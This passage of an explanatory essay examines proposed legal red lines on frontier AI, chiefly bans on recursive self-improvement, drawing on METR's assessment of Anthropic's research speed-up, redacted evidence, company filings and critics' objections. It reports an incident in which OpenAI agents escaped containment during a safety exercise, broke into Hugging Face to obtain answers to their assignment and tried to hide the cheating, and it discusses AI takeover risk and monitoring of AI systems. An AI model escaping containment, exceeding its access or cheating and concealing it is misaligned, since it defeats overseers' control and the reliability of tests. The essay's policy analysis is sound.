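| Self-improvement without human approval | Who authorized each training run, and what they knew | Says it has not reached full autonomy |
| A model that could replace all research staff | Its work compared with theirs, and its cost | Says its newest released model does not seem close |
| Progress at twice the old pace because of AI | Trends in test scores, computing power and staffing | Says it has met this threshold, based on expectations |

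Casar's proposal would have to specify which uses of AI to build AI it bans. Banning all of them would be clear, but it would outlaw the way leading developers already write software. Banning only fully autonomous AI development would allow current work to continue, but the ban might take effect too late to matter.

### Measuring the pace

The best outside evidence on the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

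METR's main public measure is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on that index about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. The same data can therefore put Anthropic above or below a threshold of 2, depending on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ.

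A red line on self-improvement also requires separating AI's contribution to faster research from other causes. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The choice of what to measure makes a large difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubled progress implies a much greater boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, and was writing in a personal capacity. The argument has three steps:

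1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. Suppose each supplies half of it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the figure at about two to three times.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor. Two to three times the progress then requires four to nine times the labor.
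3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's rough guess for the current boost is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity boost of about twelve times. This agrees with the model's estimate, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because people judge their own productivity poorly and the model's assumptions are very simple. If the estimate is even roughly right, a threshold set at doubled productivity would have been crossed long before one set at doubled progress. Anthropic notes in its policy that the two are not the same.

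Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own work in October 2026, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. It attributed one new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. But on November 29 The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

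The two Google statements may be compatible if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely or if things had changed since October. There may also be an actual difference in how much AI helps Google and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot tell, because each company measures itself with its own index and definitions. A law would have to impose one measure on all developers, and METR's figure of 1.4 shows how much the result can depend on which models the measure includes.

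### Who can see the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report gives METR's conclusions but discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it makes red lines harder to enforce. Proof that a laboratory has found a way to speed up AI research may help its rivals do the same, so the public evidence needed to enforce a red line could bring more companies closer to crossing it.

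METR had at least negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings. The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why METR's access matters. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

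METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the warning threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not. In May, METR (2026) had criticized the company's previous report more sharply, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research and relied on a weak survey of how staff used the models.

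Outsiders also cannot see much of the acceleration, because it involves models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. He endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence. Legislators could then read what METR read without publishing it. They would still need experts to interpret it, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings.

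### A threshold that halted nothing

Anthropic described the risk to investors in three successive filings as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On October 26, 2026, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened to it before. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace of progress and by "what we expect from future models".

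Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies that mislead investors can be sued, so securities law may have done more than the safety policy to make the decision public.

A company that relies on expectations can respond sooner than one that waits for test scores, because by the time scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is months old. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it withheld forecasts that METR had seen.

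Meeting the threshold did not stop any work. Under the policy, the company should record critical development activity and use AI to search those records for suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans to do more security research, examine more closely whether its models behave as intended, and strengthen internal tests of its safeguards. The company was still "evaluating the implications" on November 10. It proposes stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

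These steps could be worthwhile, and close monitoring would make a later halt easier to justify and enforce. But Anthropic's threshold is now more like a warning than a red line. A halt would require someone outside the company to set the threshold, see the evidence and have the power to order the halt. METR has seen some of the evidence but can neither set the threshold nor order a halt.

### The five explanations applied to frontier AI

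Narrow limits pass more easily than broad ones, but frontier models are hard to limit narrowly because they are general. The skill that lets a model repair a hospital's software also lets it improve the code that trains its successor. The magazine Reason argued that the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill is broad enough to criminalize today's AI. The EU addressed undressing tools by requiring safeguards in general-purpose systems. Such safeguards work when a model can refuse an outside user's request, but they would not restrain a developer that wants its own model to do what is forbidden.

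Outsiders also have trouble detecting a breach. WIRED found Meta's face recognition code because Meta had put it on millions of phones, but a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Self-improvement would take place inside the company, so a red line that applied only to sales, like Axon's promise, would not cover it.

Having few suppliers should help more here than in most of the earlier cases, since only a handful of companies can build the leading models. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. In February Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Neither statement requires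 a company to do anything unless somebody arranges a joint pause, but they suggest that the companies see an agreement binding all of them very differently from a promise that binds only one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken that advantage. A developer can't recall the copies, even if ordered to, so a red line on helping people make weapons has to take effect before such a model is released. Self-improvement is less exposed to this problem because someone with a copied model still needs enormous computing power to turn it into a better one. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

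Because frontier AI needs specialized chips, governments have something physical to count, which they lacked when they banned blinding lasers. Data centers are large, use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from only a few manufacturers. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes a safety law. Limiting chips would slow AI self-improvement, because researchers need chips for experiments, but might not stop it. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power.

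The high expected value of frontier AI is the worst sign for these campaigns, since low value was the explanation that fit the most earlier cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan, with a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. If it accepted a ban on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic, unlike Axon in 2019, would be giving up what its investors are paying for.

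In the earlier cases, promises often lasted at least as long as laws, partly because the companies had nothing to sell and no reason to reconsider. Frontier AI companies do have products to sell and reasons to reconsider. As competition grew, Anthropic revised its commitment to pause within two and a half years of making it, and OpenAI gave itself room to relax its own. A statute would at least bind competitors in the same country equally, which would remove the excuse both companies gave.

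Objections to frontier AI, unlike objections based on a product's errors, do not weaken as the technology becomes more capable, because a more capable model is more dangerous if nobody can control it. Better methods of control would weaken them. The Statement on Superintelligence allows for this by making scientific agreement on safety a condition for lifting the ban, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would make the ban on superintelligence permanent. The earlier cases suggest that such a condition is likely to cause problems unless someone other than the developers decides when it is met.

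### The argument from irreversible harm

Supporters of AI red lines argue that after the worst failures of frontier AI, nobody would be able to learn from them and write a better rule, as Detroit did with photo lineups. According to the essay on the OECD's site, fines and criminal penalties cannot deter behavior that leads to "irreversible loss of human control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, said that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes".

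If the first serious harm leaves people unable to respond, they cannot use the evidence it produces. In that case, Collingridge's own advice to prefer decisions that can be corrected later favors the ban, because governments can lift a ban but cannot reverse a loss of control.

Faster AI progress strengthens the argument for banning capabilities before products exist. The EU took three and a half years to answer the campaign against live face recognition. If AI now advances twice as fast as it used to, a similar delay would allow as much progress as seven years did before. Cotra warns that progress could keep accelerating, because each better model speeds up work on the next.

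The argument is weakest on probability. People can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any new technology, so the argument needs evidence that this disaster is likely enough to worry about. Experts disagree about that. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. METR, which had far better access than most, judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. Both could be right, since Christiano's warning concerns models that do not exist yet.

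Smaller failures may also supply some of the evidence before a large one occurs. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reports that they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Sanders cited the incident when he announced his bill, which shows that reversible accidents can prompt legislators to act on frontier AI as they did on undressing tools. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's office, and a small accident may not always come before a large one.

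### What the critics answer

Some proposed red lines are too vague to enforce, and their supporters partly admit it. The essay on the OECD's site uses the rule against "power-seeking" as an example. A system that asks for more computing power to finish an ordinary task is gaining power in a sense, and so perhaps is one that argues persuasively. The essay proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then narrowing the gray area case by case, as courts and regulators do with many laws. But this takes time, and a developer could do a great deal inside the gray area in the meantime.

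Verification is the harder problem. Supporters want developers to prove before release that a model will not cross a red line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Yet the same essay concedes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot do this, because nobody fully understands how the models work and people keep finding ways around their safeguards. Applied literally, this requirement would keep every frontier model off the market. Supporters can coherently reply that public safety should not depend on what developers find convenient, but they would then be asking for a general moratorium, which many people who signed a call for a few narrow limits may not want.

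Checking compliance in other countries is even harder. The Global Call's organizers propose an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could count chips and visit data centers, but it could not tell from outside whether the chips were being used to train a chatbot or to run an AI that was designing its successor. Inspectors would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish, and governments would be even less willing to show it to inspectors from a rival power.

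Critics also say that a country that stops will lose to one that does not. The campaigners point to treaties that rivals signed during the Cold War, including the convention against biological weapons. That example supports both sides, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons program in breach of it. The campaigners also cite treaties made without the great powers, such as the ban on land mines, but these are less useful examples because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. There are some grounds for hope. Chinese and Western scientists wrote the Beijing statement together, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Global Call. The campaigners also report that presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, but none of this obliges either government to stop anything.

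People who fear losing the race can also argue from irreversibility. An American official might say that if China built superintelligence first, the United States could never recover its position, and a Chinese official might say the reverse. Each could then treat waiting as reckless. A joint limit would address both fears only if each side could detect cheating early enough to catch up.

The last objection is that bans would deprive people of AI's benefits. Anthropic expects that AI able to improve itself could bring "enormous good for the world", in medicine and science among other fields, and a patient who dies while a moratorium delays a cure has also suffered an irreversible harm. Nobody can count such losses in advance, which makes them easy to ignore or exaggerate. Their size depends heavily on which red line governments choose. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would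 hold back medicine fairly little if developers drew it carefully, whereas a pause on all advanced AI could delay many useful products. A rule that a qualified person must understand and approve each step of an AI system's work on its successor would fall in between. It would give up part of the speed that makes self-improvement valuable, because the work could go no faster than people could check it.
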